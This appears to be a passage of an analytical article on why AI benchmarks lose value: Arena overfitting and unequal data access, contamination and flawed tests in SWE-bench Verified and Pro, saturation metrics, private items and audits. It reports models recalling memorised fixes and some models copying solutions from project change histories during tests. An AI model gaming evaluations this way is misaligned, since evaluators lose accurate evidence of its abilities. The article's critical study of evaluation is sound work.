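| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard-Auto | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

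They read this as a sign of overfitting, meaning the models had adapted to the Arena without improving in general. The MMLU scores are weak evidence of overfitting, because practice at answering open-ended requests could make a chatbot more useful without teaching it more exam facts. LMArena objects that the experiment used an LLM judge and no human votes. The result still matters for Arena-Hard-Auto, where access to the right training data can more than double a model's score.

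Companies get unequal amounts of this data. By the paper's estimate, Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Having old prompts also helps with new ones, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

LMArena's operators see less of a problem. In a statement on X quoted by The Decoder, they wrote that if testing and data help models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This is a fair answer if the Arena is meant to measure what people like, but it doesn't help a developer who uses the votes as evidence that a benchmark measures reasoning or factual accuracy.

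Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (updated in April 2026), still let companies test several versions of a model in private. Arena now marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes after its release. If a company lists a model early and then releases a different one, Arena removes the listed model until it can test the public version. These rules deal with lucky scores and swapped models, but companies can still choose whichever version voters like best.

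### SWE-bench Verified, 2024 to 2026

SWE-bench Verified started with unusually careful human checks. The original SWE-bench took real bug reports from public software projects and used the projects' own tests to decide whether a model had fixed the bug. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of these tasks. Three people labelled each task, and a serious objection from any of them removed it. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose the final 500 from the rest. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% on the original benchmark.

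The bug reports and fixes were public, so OpenAI warned at the time that models had probably been trained on some of the tasks, which researchers call contamination.

Eighteen months later, the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised others to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

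- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function with a particular name that the task never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task hadn't asked for.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones o3 had trouble with. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%. If nobody could solve those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%, so models at 80.9% would have had almost no room to improve.

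Yet a model later scored 93.9%, as noted in the comparison with SWE-bench Pro. Unless OpenAI's reviewers were too strict, it must have passed about 50 of the 82 flawed tasks by guessing the hidden requirements or remembering the fixes.

OpenAI found direct evidence of memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about the tasks. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some tasks or their official fixes, sometimes word for word.

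This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points that added to their scores. Its evidence therefore doesn't fully support its statement that higher scores "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real-world ability. There is a stronger case against using the benchmark to compare leading models. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) found that the scores of neighbouring entries in the benchmark's top ten differ by less than the errors in its tests.

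OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but the recommendation lasted five months. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken. An automated review supervised by researchers counted 200, and human engineers counted 249. Even with the lower count, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. This is possible partly because some tests accepted incomplete fixes.

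Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings. It had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. This differs from contamination because the models found the answers during the test.

### How quickly do benchmarks stop separating the best models?

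*The Benchmark Ceiling* describes how improving models master the easy items first, after which those items no longer help to separate the models. A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are close to its ceiling and too similar to tell apart.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They compared the best model's score, $s_1$, with the fifth-best, $s_5$:

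$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1-s_5}{SE}$$

Here $SE$ is the standard error of the difference. $S$ is 1 when the top five models have the same score, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between first and fifth grows. Akhtar and colleagues treat a value of 0.7 or above as high. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated.

That count depends heavily on an unusual choice. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of items in the standard error with its square root, so 500 items count as about 22. Suppose that on a 500-item benchmark, the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 86%. Their formula gives a saturation of 0.84, which is high, while the ordinary standard error gives 0.02, which is low. When they tried the ordinary formula on their data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five.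 The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the study is better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

By the study's measure, many benchmarks saturate within two years. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. A speaker on Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* podcast estimates that most benchmarks saturate within months and very good ones in a year or two.

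Larger benchmarks were less saturated, as expected from their smaller standard errors. Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference to saturation.

Scoring can also saturate while the tasks can still tell models apart. Hu rescored eight benchmarks for AI agents and found that much of the saturation came from reducing each attempt to a pass or a fail. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming contest problems, the contest scores separate the top ten entries, but all ten tie when they are scored only on whether they beat the median human. Giving credit for how good a solution is can therefore make an old benchmark useful again without new tasks.

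Saturation isn't always a problem. If a benchmark's items are sound and nearly every model gets them right, developers may have solved the task. They can keep the benchmark to check that new models haven't got worse, and stop using it to choose between the best ones.

### Private and fresh items

Keeping a benchmark's questions private makes it harder to train on them. But many leading models run only on their developers' servers, so testing them means sending the questions there. *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that companies can collect all the Arena prompts that reach their models this way. A private benchmark may therefore become less private each time someone uses it, unless the developer promises not to keep the questions.

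Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between private and public benchmarks and concluded that keeping a benchmark private isn't enough to prevent saturation. But only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to tell whether privacy helps. Privacy also can't stop models from improving until they reach the highest possible score.

Privacy also makes errors harder for outsiders to find. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's internal Expert-SWE benchmark, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1%. OpenAI published no details of what the benchmark contains or how it was checked. Private tasks are also expensive, because developers have to write them rather than collect them from public websites.

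Another option is to keep adding new items. LiveCodeBench, for example, records when each of its programming problems was published, so developers can test a model on problems newer than its training data. A model may score lower on these than on older problems because of contamination, or because the new problems are harder.

An older model can help separate the effect of contamination from that of harder problems. Suppose a new model scores 80% on old problems and 70% on new ones, while an older model, trained before either set appeared, scores 60% and 57%. The new problems seem to be about 3 points harder, so contamination might explain the other 7 points of the new model's drop. With 300 problems in each set, that 7-point estimate would have a standard error of about 5 points, so it could be due to chance. Developers would need many more problems or several models of each kind.

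New items also make it harder to track progress, because a score of 70% this year may not mean the same as 70% last year. Developers can solve this by running some older models on every new edition, as long as those models remain available.

### Published audits and repeated validation

Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail that reports what reviewers found, which hidden requirements the tests contain and what the developers did about leaks. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the audit trail would also give a separate score for that part. OpenAI published the results of both its SWE-bench audits but not its verdict on each task, so others can't exclude the broken tasks and recalculate the scores.

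Audits take a lot of work. In the audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, at least six engineers reviewed each task, for a total of more than 800 reviews. For SWE-bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspicious tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews. AI agents can now do some of this work. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, the categories of flaws that agents identified overlapped with those of human reviewers in 74% of cases. A detailed public audit can also reveal private questions. Developers could avoid this by letting an independent auditor see the questions and publish only a summary.

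Finally, developers can repeat the validation as new models appear. They should report the results for the new models separately, because the old ones can hide a failure. Suppose a benchmark has a rho of 0.93 with people's rankings of 20 models. Five new models then take the top five places in both rankings, but in reverse order. Across all 25 models, rho rises to 0.95, even though anyone who used the benchmark to choose among the top five would pick the one people ranked fifth.

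The new check also needs a criterion that developers haven't been tuning their models for. Experts could compare the models' work on fresh tasks without seeing the models' names, but this is slow. In GDPval, each comparison took over an hour on average. Ten models form 45 pairs, so comparing each pair on 20 tasks would take over 900 hours. Few developers could do that every few months. It would take less time to compare only the newest models with their closest rivals, and to repeat the full study when a new kind of training or a sudden jump in scores gives reason to doubt the old result.
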